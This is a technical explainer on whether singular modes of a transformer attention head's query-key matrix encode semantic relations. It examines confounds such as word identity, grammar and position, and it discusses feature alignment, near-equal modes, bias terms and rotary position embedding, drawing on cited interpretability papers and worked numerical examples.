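# What would show that a singular mode of a language model's query-key matrix encodes a semantic relation

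## Singular modes and the claim that they are semantic

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, process sequences of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and in an image it is a small square patch. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, want to explain why a given head connects one pair of tokens and not another. One proposal splits the head's scoring rule into simple components, called singular modes, and describes each in words. In image models, researchers have found a mode through which patches of an animal's face attend to patches of its eyes and nose. Researchers now make similar claims about language models, but these are harder to check because a mode that seems to link related meanings may instead respond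 to particular words, a grammatical pattern or distance in the text.

### From an attention score to a singular mode

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers or, in large models, tens of thousands. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, the same for every occurrence of the token, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Below, x_i is the residual stream vector of token i. After a few layers, x_i also reflects the surrounding text, so "bank" has different vectors in "the savings bank" and "the river bank".

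A head reads these vectors and adds its output back to them. Elhage and colleagues show that its work splits into two separable operations, selecting the tokens to read from and copying something out of them. The modes at issue here belong to the selection. The head multiplies x_i by a trained matrix W_Q, which gives a query, and multiplies each candidate x_j by another trained matrix W_K, which gives a key. Queries and keys are short vectors, and their length d_h is often 64 or 128. The attention score of query token i for key token j is their dot product over the square root of that length:

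s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_h = x_i^T M x_j / √d_h, where M = W_Q^T W_K

The softmax function turns the scores of token i into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Token i then receives information from each token in proportion to its weight. In a typical language model, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

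W_Q and W_K enter the score only through their product, so the query-key matrix M contains everything that the head's weights determine about which tokens attend to which. The formula omits the normalisation step that rescales x before it enters the head, and the constant bias terms that some models add to queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues fold both into the weights, up to a scaling factor. The formula also omits rotary position embedding, which many newer language models use. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the effective M changes with the distance between the two tokens.

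Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of the simplest possible matrices, each the product of one column and one row:

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

The vectors u_1, u_2 and so on have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and the same goes for the v's. The strengths σ_k are never negative and run from the largest to the smallest. M has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but everything in it passes through queries and keys of length d_h, so at most d_h terms are non-zero. One triple (u_k, σ_k, v_k) is a singular mode: a query direction, a strength and a key direction. Putting the sum into the score formula splits the score exactly, and the contribution of mode k is

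σ_k (x_i·u_k)(v_k·x_j) / √d_h

The mode's contribution to the score therefore depends on two projections, the query token's vector on u_k and the key token's vector on v_k. Suppose σ_k is 4, d_h is 64 and the projections are 2 and 3. The mode adds 4 × 2 × 3 / √64 = 3 to the score, which multiplies the key token's exponential in the softmax by about 20. Projections of −2 and −3 also add 3, while projections with opposite signs lower the score. A mode thus has two poles, one where both projections are positive and one where both are negative. The two poles can be unrelated. For example, one might join tools to trades while the other joins closing brackets to opening ones.

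Papers write M differently depending on whether token vectors are columns or rows. With columns, M is W_Q^T W_K. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses rows and writes W_Q W_K^T. This is the same matrix with the same modes, because the paper's weight matrices are the transposes of those in the column convention. Mixing the two conventions produces a different, smaller matrix of size d_h by d_h. From here on, M means W_Q^T W_K, with u_k on the query side and v_k on the key side.

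### The claim in vision transformers

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, were the first to describe singular modes of the query-key matrix as semantic. They began by asking whether an image patch attends mostly to similar patches, which would group the parts of an object together, or to dissimilar ones, which would supply context. They studied 16 vision transformers from six families. On 2,001 images that each show one odd object among many similar ones, most models put more attention on the same object in early layers, and attention to other objects and the background grew with depth.

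The decomposition also provides a second measure, the cosine similarity between u_k and v_k. The closer the two vectors are in direction, the more the mode pairs like with like. The average over modes, weighted by strength, was high in early layers and fell with depth. In some models it dropped to zero in the middle layers, and in several it rose again near the last layer.

To find out what each mode responds to, they searched the ImageNet validation set for the eight images that scored highest on it. An image's score was the highest projection of any patch on the query direction multiplied by the highest projection of any patch on the key direction. They then mapped the query projections in red and the key projections in cyan on each image, to show which regions attend to which. In the DINO model, the first mode of head 4 in layer 6 showed an animal's face in red and its eyes, nose and mouth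 in cyan. In other modes, the lower part of a car attended to the upper part and the wheels, a fish in someone's hand attended to the person, and a kettle attended to its background. Modes in early layers mostly responded to colour or texture, and sometimes to position in the image.

One of Pan and colleagues' measurements uses human labels from ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have marked out and named the objects. For each mode, they took the five images with the strongest attention, found the object with the highest projection on u_k relative to its area and the object with the highest projection on v_k, and computed how often the two were the same object. They were the same more often in early layers than in late ones, with large differences between models. This fits the account of grouping and context, but it is weak evidence about whether a mode is semantic. Where u_k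 and v_k point in nearly the same direction, the two maps nearly coincide, so the same object scores highest on both even if the mode responds only to the colour brown.

The semantic claim rests on the galleries of top images. The supplement to the paper's latest version, from January 2025, shows example modes from four of the 16 models and further modes for single images of a dog, a car and a person, which Pan and colleagues say they picked by hand. They call "many" of the interactions semantic but give no count, no criterion for what qualifies, and no blind ratings. They compare the cosine similarities with those of random vectors but show no galleries for random directions, which is probably the most serious gap. The DINO model has 12 layers of 12 heads with 64 modes each, or 9,216 in total. If one mode in a hundred looked meaningful by luck, there would be about 92 to choose from.

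Pan and colleagues also do not report, in the paper or its supplement, removing a mode to see whether the model's output changes. Nor do they show images from the middle of a mode's range, where the mode contributes to the score but is not near its maximum. They look at singular vectors in particular because these stay the same under any rewriting of W_Q and W_K that leaves every score unchanged. This makes the vectors well defined but not necessarily meaningful.

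The face-and-eyes description may still be right, and eight such images in a row are some evidence for it. But this kind of evidence only suggests a hypothesis.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* addresses the open question of what drives the strongest modes, whose nature it says "often remains ambiguous". Position, image content or just the average activation might drive them. The method averages the vectors at each position over 5,000 ImageNet images and subtracts the overall mean to get a positional part. What remains of each vector after removing the overall mean and the positional part is treated as content. Projecting each part onto a mode's two directions then shows how much of the mode's activity comes from where a patch is and how much from what varies between images. In the two models tested, most modes were clearly driven by either position or content,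 and interactions that involve content carried most of the energy.

The paper treats content and semantics as the same thing, which its method cannot support. Content here includes everything about a patch that changes from one image to the next, so a mode that pairs blue patches with white ones would count as pure content. To check that content had been separated from position, the paper tested whether a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the vectors) could recover a patch's position from the content part. It could not, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting each position's average already removes most of what a linear probe could use. Still, the method rules out position as a rival explanation for a large share of modes in vision, which the galleries do not do.

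### From image patches to words

Pan and colleagues close by remarking that their method "can be easily adapted" to other kinds of data, such as language. The algebra does carry over, but the results are harder to interpret by inspection. Someone who looks at a highlighted image patch sees an eye, and can also see whether all eight images share a colour or whether the patch always sits in the same corner. Shared properties like these are harder to spot in highlighted words. If "scalpel" appears in a list of top examples, the reason could be its spelling, part of speech, rarity, place in the sentence or meaning, but a human reader will tend to notice the meaning.

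These properties also occur together in ordinary text. Names of tools are nouns, often follow an article, are often objects of verbs, and are much rarer than pronouns. If a mode responds to the name of a tool in eight passages, it could be responding to any of these properties, and eighty more passages from the same corpus would not help much to tell which.

Published data show this problem for word frequency. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, treat singular vectors of language models, including those of W_Q^T W_K, as features that a second model can describe automatically. They also measured how far each of 800 words from 16 categories moves a model's answers to 150 questions, which they call the word's information. Words with more specific meanings had more information, and so did rarer words. They report that singular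 vectors point towards words with more information, most clearly for the matrix that governs what a head copies. A direction that ranks words by specificity is therefore likely to rank them partly by rarity. Cho and colleagues checked that the number of subword pieces does not explain their pattern, but this does not separate rarity from specificity.

The word "semantic" has a loose meaning in this literature. Cho and colleagues test whether information passes more easily between matched words, such as "Newton" and "he", than between mismatched ones, such as "Newton" and "she". One of their three sets pairs singular nouns with "is" and plural nouns with "are". The effect appears in their data, but this pairing is number agreement, which most linguists would call grammar. Here, a semantic relation is a relation between what two tokens mean in context, one that holds when the wording, grammar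 and distance change.

### Four readings of one mode

Suppose that a mode makes a large contribution in the sentence "The carpenter sharpened the plane", with "plane" as the query token and "carpenter" as the key token. On the semantic reading, the mode links a tool to the person whose trade uses it. It should therefore respond just as strongly to "scalpel" and "surgeon", whatever the grammatical construction and however far apart the words are. It should not respond when "plane" means an aircraft.

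On the lexical reading, the mode responds to the specific words "carpenter" and "plane", to a short list of such words, or to a property that a word has in any context, such as its rarity. Heads that behave like this are well known. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes duplicate token heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the same token. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) identifies heads in translation models that attend to the rarest tokens in a sentence. One model can also have separate heads for meaning and wording. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy whole concepts from heads that copy literal tokens. In its ablations (experiments that disable part of a model), the concept heads were vital for copying tasks that depend on word meaning, and the token heads mattered for verbatim copying.

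The mode may instead encode a grammatical relation. "Plane" is the object of "sharpened" and "carpenter" is its subject, so the mode may connect objects to the subjects of their verbs, whatever the words mean. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports heads in the language model BERT that specialise in particular grammatical dependencies. A head's pattern can also be as simple as favouring one part of speech. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), nouns receive 43% of one head's attention, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. However, a model may not rely on heads with grammatical patterns for its grammar. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), intervening on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects changed the model's syntactic predictions more than intervening on random heads did, but on only one of the study's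 two measures.

Finally, "carpenter" is three tokens before "plane" (counting each word as one token), and a positional mode would respond to that distance alone. Positional heads are common and easy to recognise. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* calls a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position is the token just before or just after.

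All of these readings pick out the same key token in the carpenter sentence, so we need other sentences to tell them apart. The table shows which key token each reading predicts will stand out for the italicized query token. A dash means the reading predicts none.

| Sentence | Semantic | Lexical | Syntactic | Positional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter sharpened the *plane*. | carpenter | carpenter | carpenter | carpenter |
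| Surgeons complain that nobody ever returns a borrowed *scalpel*. | Surgeons | – | nobody | returns |
| The carpenter heard that fog had delayed the *plane*. | – | carpenter | fog | had |
| The rumour finally reached the youngest *cousin*. | – | – | rumour | reached |
| Snow fell on Monday and again on *Friday*. | – | – | – | and |

A supporter of the semantic reading would think of the sentence about surgeons first, but it is not enough on its own. Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors in the lookup table, before the model has processed any context. "Scalpel" may start out close to "chisel" and to the tool sense of "plane", so a mode that depends only on these initial vectors would pass. The sentence about fog can detect such a mode, because "plane" starts with the same vector in both carpenter sentences and only the context makes it an aircraft. A mode that responds to "carpenter"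 and "plane" in both has not been shown to track meaning in context, even if it also responds to many pairs like "surgeon" and "scalpel". A real test needs many sentences of each type, with words that differ as little as possible in other respects.

More than one of the readings can be true at once. *exBERT* (2019), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention, examines a head that looks purely positional. In a search that started from the word "of", the head attended to the next word in all 50 of the closest matches. But the matched words also tended to be prepositions, and the words after them tended to be possessives such as "its". For a mode that behaves like this head, the useful question is how much of the contribution each property accounts for.

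Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, give an example of a semantic reading of whole heads that did not hold up. They looked for heads that help a model settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the very small language model Pythia-14M, one head gave the disambiguating word an average attention of 0.76, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. Its attention to that word also rose during training at about the time the model got better at distinguishing the senses. But in all the original sentences the disambiguating word came directly before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would have scored well too.

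Rivière and Trott therefore put "kind of" between the two words in one set of sentences, and in another they used a verb to disambiguate the noun, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". The heads they had found in Pythia-14M attended to the disambiguating word less reliably in these sentences, and their behavior depended heavily on its position and part of speech. In Pythia-410M, a model about thirty times larger, several heads still attended to it.

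## When singular vectors coincide with features a model uses

The semantic, lexical, syntactic and positional readings of the carpenter mode all assume that the mode is one thing with one explanation. This assumption needs separate support, because singular value decomposition returns a full set of modes for any matrix, even one of random numbers, and takes no account of which properties of tokens the model has learned to represent.

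Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents a property of a token, such as being plural or naming a tool, by adding a particular direction, called a feature, to the token's vector. On this view, a token's vector is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its strength. If u_k and v_k coincide with two features, mode k is easy to explain because it raises the score when the query token has one feature and the key token has the other. Otherwise, the mode may mix several unrelated features, in which case any short description of it will be wrong.

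### Which changes of coordinates matter

Pan and colleagues chose singular vectors because these do not depend on the choice of axes inside the head. To see why, take any invertible matrix A of size d_h by d_h, and replace W_K with A W_K and W_Q with (A^-1)^T W_Q. The queries and keys now look completely different, but the product is the same:

((A^-1)^T W_Q)^T (A W_K) = W_Q^T A^-1 A W_K = W_Q^T W_K = M

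Without rotary position embedding, the two versions of the head, before and after the change of basis, give the same scores on every input, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An explanation that relies on single rows of W_Q or W_K therefore explains only one version. Pan and colleagues mention earlier work on language models that interpreted matching rows of the two matrices as pairs. A change of basis scrambles these pairs but leaves M and its singular vectors unchanged.

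The singular vectors depend on lengths and angles in the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream only rotates the singular vectors with it, but stretching some coordinates more than others changes the decomposition. Such stretching is routine, since the normalisation step before a head multiplies each coordinate by a trained number called the gain. A researcher can apply the gains to the token's vector or fold them into the weights. If M is the query-key matrix and G is the diagonal matrix of gains, folding replaces M with GMG, which changes the modes but leaves every score the same.

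For example, let M be [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose modes have strengths 3 and 1. The stronger mode points at 45 degrees to the first axis. Folding in gains of 2 and 1 gives [[8, 2], [2, 2]], whose stronger mode points at about 17 degrees. This is a different mode, because folding turns a projection on the old direction (1, 1) into a projection on (2, 1), which lies at about 27 degrees. Two researchers, one using M and the other using the folded matrix, would therefore measure different properties of the same tokens and could get different lists of top examples for "the strongest mode" of one head.

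The problem doesn't arise if M has only one non-zero mode, because such a matrix factors into a column and a row in only one way, up to scale. With two or more modes, the singular vectors on each side must be orthogonal, and vectors that are orthogonal before the stretch are usually not orthogonal after it. So the singular vectors are natural axes for a head only relative to some way of measuring the residual stream. A published description of a mode should state whether the matrix included the gains, and it is worth checking that the description holds with and without them.

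### A toy model with visible features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when and why singular vectors should line up with features. Nobody knows a real language model's features in advance, so they trained a very small model in which they could observe the features and the singular vectors directly and compare them.

The model has 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each training input activates random features at random strengths, and the token's vector is the sum of the active features. The first training objective rewards the model for recovering all 20 strengths from the token's 10 numbers. With this objective alone, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, which spreads them evenly and limits how much they interfere. Franco and colleagues then added an attention head and a second objective, which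 trains the head to attend when one chosen feature is present in the query token and another is present in the key token.

After training, M had a single large singular value. That mode's query direction aligned with the chosen query feature, and its key direction with the chosen key feature. Both features had also become perpendicular to all the others. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to learn 20 pairs at once, with target scores that fell from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the modes' strengths were in the same order as the target scores.

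Let x_1 be the query feature and y_1 the key feature, where the subscripts label features rather than token positions. For the head, x_1^T M y_1 must be large, and the same expression with any other query feature must be small. This pushes M y_1 towards x_1 and, similarly, M^T x_1 towards y_1. Applying M and then M^T to y_1 therefore gives roughly a multiple of y_1, so y_1 is approximately a key-side singular vector.

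Theorem 1 of the paper makes this precise for one pair of features. Let Σ_X be the sum of x x^T over all query-side features x, and Σ_Y the same sum over the key-side features. Then the trained M has a single mode, with

u_1 ∝ Σ_X^-1 x_1 and v_1 ∝ Σ_Y^-1 y_1

Multiplying by Σ_X^-1 is called whitening, and it corrects for overlap with other features. Suppose there are only two query features in two dimensions, x_1 along the first axis and x_2 at 60 degrees to it. Then Σ_X^-1 x_1 points at −30 degrees, perpendicular to x_2. The singular vector is therefore the best detector for x_1, since it responds to x_1 and not to x_2, but it differs from x_1 itself. A researcher who compared the two would find a cosine similarity of 0.87, even though the mode detects x_1 without any interference from x_2. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X would recover the feature, but this requires knowing Σ_X, and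 hence the other features.

The proof covers less than the statement suggests. The head should score 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, but a matrix generally cannot do this exactly when there are more features than dimensions. The proof therefore starts from a "teacher" head whose matrix is the closest least-squares fit, and this matrix is already the product of the two whitened features. It then shows that a second head trained to imitate the teacher's attention ends up with the same matrix. This step is sound, because heads with equal attention weights can differ in their scores only by a constant across the keys, and random tokens vary in enough directions to force the two matrices to agree. But the whitened form comes from the choice of teacher. The simulations matter more here because their target depends directly on which features are present.

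Corollary 1 covers the easiest case, in which the features spread evenly in all directions. Σ_X and Σ_Y are then multiples of the identity matrix, so whitening only rescales vectors, and the singular vectors coincide exactly with x_1 and y_1. Theorem 2 allows for a small departure from even spread. If the departure has size c on both sides, the sine of the angle between feature and singular vector is below τ/(1 − τ), where τ = 4c² + 4c. A sine cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when c is below about 0.11.

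GPT-2 Small is far outside that range. Franco and colleagues estimated c for each of its layers using published sparse autoencoders, and got values between 10 and 55. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks internal vectors down into a large dictionary of directions, and they used the 24,576 directions in each dictionary as stand-ins for features. At c = 10, the most crowded direction carries 11 times as much of the features as the average direction. The theorem therefore does not guarantee alignment in GPT-2 Small, and the case for alignment under realistic conditions depends on an experiment.

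Here they froze the toy model's features and trained only the head, so the features could not adapt to the head. They started with evenly spread features, then stretched them all along one random direction, with c between 0 and 50. The head had four pairs to learn. For each feature, they took the highest cosine similarity with any singular vector on its side, then averaged these values. The mean stayed above 0.75 even when c was near 50.

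A cosine of 0.75, or an angle of 41 degrees, is a modest result in 10 dimensions, though Franco and colleagues call it good alignment. A random direction in 10 dimensions has an expected cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular axes. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, with 64 modes, the chance value would be about 0.1, and 0.75 would be impressive. Stretching along a single direction is also a mild form of crowding, because c measures only how crowded the worst direction is, not how many directions are crowded. Correcting the singular vectors with Σ_X improved the match considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts. This suggests that the head learned the right detectors and that the raw singular vectors are a distorted guide to the features.

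### From one head to a language model

The toy model also differs from a real one in how common its features are. By default, each feature is present in about half of all tokens, whereas a property such as naming a surgical instrument is rare in text. Alignment held when Franco and colleagues made features rarer, down to a probability of 0.038. Below that, the pairs occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. Alignment also held across changes in the number of features (10 to 30), the head dimension (4 to 10) and the random seed. These checks make the toy result solid, but all of these runs used a single head.

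The number of heads matters because the features in the toy model move during training. Franco and colleagues followed a run with four pairs and found that the first query direction settled at around step 1,500. The second shifted until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly turned perpendicular to the first. Theorem 3 gives a reason: if interference between features is penalised and the head already has a mode for the first pair, the best place for the second pair is at right angles to it, provided the head performs just as well. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads that read the same residual stream, so a feature that is perpendicular to everything else one head uses may not be perpendicular to everything the other heads use. Franco and colleagues list how several heads behave together as an open question.

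A head may also need to match more feature pairs than it has dimensions. With a head dimension of 5 and up to 10 pairs to learn, the toy head used a separate mode for each of the pairs with the highest targets and combined all the remaining pairs in its weakest mode. The same happened with a head dimension of 10 and up to 20 pairs. A mode that combines pairs will also match the query feature of one pair with the key feature of another. If one pair dominates the corpus, the mode's top examples could seem to show a single relation, and a description based on them would then fail on other text.

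Weak modes may matter in practice. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Franco and colleagues observed that the modes that contribute most to a head's preference for one token are often among those with the smallest singular values. Nobody has checked whether these modes are packed like the toy model's weakest mode. Checking would require a list of the features that the head uses.

The paper does not directly examine features in real models, which it states is outside its scope. If singular vectors align with features, a few modes should account for most of a head's preference. The paper tests this prediction in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using randomly rotated singular vectors for comparison. The result is consistent with alignment but does not identify any feature. For evidence that features found this way are interpretable, the paper cites earlier studies, including Pan and colleagues'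 work on vision transformers, which presents hand-picked galleries. Franco and colleagues also mention the rival possibility that some singular vectors in real models point in directions crowded with features and so do not match any single one.

Even perfect alignment between singular vectors and features would not show that a mode encodes a semantic relation. Franco and colleagues count a direction as a feature if it is consistent and plays a role in the model, and by "semantic consistency" they mean that a head's attention depends on whether the feature is present. "This token is the word *plane*" and "this token follows a full stop" both qualify. Alignment would show that a mode is a sensible unit to test, but the tests for wording, grammar and position would still be needed.

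### Modes of nearly equal strength

When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their singular vectors by a large angle, a problem the toy model avoids by design. For example, the singular vectors of [[5.05, 0], [0, 5.00]], which are its query and key directions, lie along the two axes. Adding 0.05 to each of the two zeros, a change of about 1% of the large entries, rotates the singular vectors about 32 degrees away from the axes.

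A token whose vector is (1, 0), as both query and key, has a total score of 5.05 under both matrices, before division by √d_h. In the diagonal matrix, the first mode contributes all of it. In the altered matrix, the first mode contributes 3.68 and the second 1.37. If the second strength had been 1.00 instead of 5.00, the same change would have turned the singular vectors by less than one degree. Wedin's theorem, a standard result that Franco and colleagues use in their proof of Theorem 2, explains the difference. It bounds the sine of the angle of rotation by the size of the change divided by the gap between the singular values.

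With exactly equal strengths, the modes are not even defined. Suppose that a head links tool names to trades and dish names to restaurants, with the same strength σ and with all the features perpendicular. Write t and d for the two query features and t' and d' for the matching key features. M is then σ (t t'^T + d d'^T). But it is just as correctly

½σ [(t + d)(t' + d')^T + (t − d)(t' − d')^T]

and a computer may return either version. In the second version, the first mode gives a positive score when a tool name meets a restaurant, and the second mode cancels it exactly. A researcher who studied the first mode alone would report a relation between tools and restaurants that the head does not compute.

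Franco and colleagues gave every pair in their multi-pair runs a different target score, so they never had modes with nearly equal strengths. Such modes are hard to avoid in a trained language model. If the strengths of a head's 64 modes range from 6 down to 0.5, the average gap between neighbours is less than 0.1. Small changes in the weights, from a few more training steps or from storing numbers at lower precision, can then rotate individual modes substantially while barely changing the head's behaviour.

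Modes with nearly equal singular values are best tested together. The space they span is stable as long as their singular values are well separated from the rest, and so is the sum of their contributions to a score. A researcher could find these groups by changing the weights slightly, repeating the decomposition, and seeing which singular vectors move. If u_12 and u_13 turn into mixtures of each other while the plane they span barely changes, the semantic claim should be about the plane. Even a well-separated mode has an arbitrary sign, since flipping both u_k and v_k gives the same mode, so which pole comes out positive has no meaning.

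Some evidence suggests that single modes are often enough. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend to a particular token. It splits the output of each earlier part along the head's singular directions and removes the most important pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the signals it found used one singular direction. However, the method favours this result, because it works with single directions and stops removing them once the attention falls below the threshold. It also doesn't test whether slightly different weights would have produced the same direction.

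### Bias terms

Models with bias terms, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, add a vector b_Q to every query and a vector b_K to every key. Multiplying out the dot product, again without the division by √d_h, gives four terms:

x_i^T M x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q · b_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for all keys, so the softmax cancels them. The third term remains because it depends on the key token, and it makes the head favour some key tokens whatever the query is. Pan and colleagues leave the bias out because it does not depend on the input. This is reasonable for studying how two tokens interact, but the decomposition then does not account for all of the head's attention.

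ACC++ incorporates the bias by adding a constant vector c_Q to each query token's vector, chosen so that W_Q c_Q = b_Q, and does the same on the key side. Such a vector exists whenever W_Q has full rank, meaning that none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. The score is then a single expression in M again, and the bias is divided among the modes. In mode k, the query side becomes (x_i + c_Q)·u_k.

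This share can mislead someone looking for relations. Suppose c_Q·u_k is 3 and x_i·u_k varies only between −0.5 and 0.5. The query side of the mode then stays close to 3, so for every query the mode raises the attention scores of key tokens with a positive projection on v_k. If these keys are names of tools, the mode encodes a kind of word rather than a relation between two words. In a model without bias terms, the mean residual stream vector can have the same effect. A researcher claiming a relation should therefore show that the mode's contribution changes with the query token as well as the key token.

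### Rotary position embedding

Rotary position embedding creates a larger problem. It divides the d_h coordinates of a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. At distance Δ, the effective query-key matrix is

M(Δ) = W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K

Here R(Δ) is the combined rotation for distance Δ. M is M(0), the matrix for distance zero. Two different tokens in a text are never at distance zero, so M gives exact scores only for tokens attending to themselves.

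The rotation also weakens the argument from invariance. A general change of basis A still leaves M unchanged, but it now changes the scores because R(Δ) stands between W_Q^T and W_K. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) reports that the only changes that preserve the whole family are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair of coordinates. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also finds two free numbers per pair, or 64 instead of 4,096 for d_h = 64. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that no other freedom remains on the query-key side. Two heads can therefore have the same M, and so the same modes, but still attend differently at every distance between two different tokens.

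At nonzero distances, the query directions u_1, u_2 and so on still cover everything the head can read from a query token, and likewise for the keys, because the rotation acts inside the head, after W_Q and W_K have picked out what the head reads. But the score becomes a double sum over terms (x_i·u_k) C_kl(Δ) (v_l·x_j), where C_kl(Δ) = u_k^T M(Δ) v_l. At distance zero, C_kl is σ_k if k and l are equal and zero otherwise. At other distances, the query direction of one mode can interact with the key direction of any other, so 64 terms become up to 4,096. The claim that a mode matches one query feature to one key feature is therefore exact only at distance zero.

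ACC++ handles this by rotating the tokens instead of the matrix. It replaces x_i with a vector whose query under the ordinary W_Q equals the rotated query of x_i, and does the same for the keys. One decomposition of M per head then gives every score exactly. This again requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank, and in practice they should also be far from rank-deficient. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that the condition number of both matrices, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, was always below 1,000 in their three models and usually much lower.

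The scores are exact, but the split between modes now depends on the tokens' positions in the text. Consider a head with d_h = 2, where W_Q is the identity matrix and W_K has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. M then has one mode along each axis, with strengths 2 and 1. Let the rotation be one degree per token, and let a token with vector (1, 0) attend to itself. At position 0, the first mode contributes 2 and the second contributes nothing. At position 90, where the rotation is a quarter turn, the total is still 2, but all of it comes from the second mode. In general, adding a paragraph before a sentence could shift contributions from one mode to another without changing any distance within the sentence. A claim based on folded tokens should therefore hold when the same sentence appears at several positions.

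Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, instead use M as an approximation to find modes that a model can do without. They score each mode by multiplying its strength by the geometric mean of two variances, which measure how much real tokens differ along u_k and along v_k. They then keep the highest-scoring modes and apply the rotation as usual. They defend the approximation by pointing out that the rotation cannot make a head read any new direction, and that it preserves length, so it does not make errors grow with distance.

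They also tested it on Llama-2-7B. Removing low-scoring modes in layers 8 to 11, which their method had marked as redundant, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) from 5.47 to 5.58. Removing modes in layers 4 to 7, which it had not marked, raised it to 8.11. So M contains enough information to distinguish these two groups of layers. But the claim that some modes are dispensable is about which directions the head reads. It does not require u_k and v_k to belong together at a distance of ten tokens, as a semantic reading does.

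The procedure, as Sanyal and colleagues describe it, would also change attention scores at non-zero distances even if they kept every mode. They replace W_Q and W_K with new matrices built from the singular vectors, then apply the original rotation to the resulting queries and keys. This changes the basis inside the head. Only a few changes of basis preserve scores under rotary embedding, and this is generally not one of them. The small loss in layers 8 to 11 shows only that the model can tolerate the disturbance there. Their variance score also gives zero to a mode whose query side is constant, although such a mode can still favour some keys over others, as a bias does.

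Each treatment has a drawback for testing a semantic claim. Folding gives the true scores but makes a token's projections depend on its position. Using M avoids this dependence but gives a score that the model computes only at distance zero. Sanyal and colleagues leave decomposing the whole family M(Δ) to future work.

C_kk(Δ) provides a simple check that needs only the weights, because it measures how strongly the two directions of mode k still interact at distance Δ. If it stays close to σ_k over the distances in the test sentences, and the terms that link mode k to other modes stay small, M describes the mode well. There is some reason to expect this of semantic modes. When Franco and colleagues added rotary embedding to their toy model, with contexts of 16 tokens, the features that had to match at any distance ended up in the slowly turning coordinates and still aligned with the singular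 vectors of M. A relation in meaning should also hold at any distance, so a head that computes one may use slow coordinates for the same reason. If C_kk(Δ) instead changes sign within the length of a sentence, the mode raises the attention score between its two features at some distances and lowers it at others.

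## What one mode adds to an attention score

Whichever matrix a researcher decomposes, each mode's contribution to a score is proportional to the product of two projections. For example, a mode might have strength σ = 5 in a head with d_h = 64, and a query token might have a projection of 2 on the mode's query direction. If two key tokens have projections of 1.5 and −0.5 on the key direction, the mode adds 5 × 2 × 1.5 / √64 = 1.875 to the first key token's score and 5 × 2 × (−0.5) / √64 = −0.625 to the second's. The difference is 2.5, so the mode multiplies the ratio of the first key token's attention weight to the second's by e^2.5, or about 12.

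That is a large effect, but the other 63 modes also influence where the head attends. If their combined contribution to the score is 3 higher for the second key than for the first, the second key still receives more weight. We also can't conclude from these numbers that the mode relates the query token to the first key, because it might give that key a similar advantage for any query.

### Key preference and interaction

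Write a_i for the query projection x_i·u_k and b_j for the key projection v_k·x_j, and let ā and b̄ be their averages over a large sample of text. The product then splits into three terms:

a_i b_j = a_i b̄ + ā (b_j − b̄) + (a_i − ā)(b_j − b̄)

Multiplying each term by σ_k / √d_h gives its contribution to the score. The term a_i b̄ is the same for every key token, so the softmax cancels it. The key preference, ā (b_j − b̄), varies between keys but is the same for every query, so it makes certain tokens attract attention from anywhere in the text. Only the interaction, (a_i − ā)(b_j − b̄), depends on both tokens, so only it can express a relation between them.

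Suppose the average query projection in the example is 1.8. Key preference then accounts for 2.25 of the gap of 2.5, and the interaction for the remaining 0.25. An average query already favours the first key by a factor of 9.5, and this query raises that factor by only 28%. If the average is 0, the whole gap comes from the interaction. A list of the token pairs with the largest contributions could look much the same in both cases.

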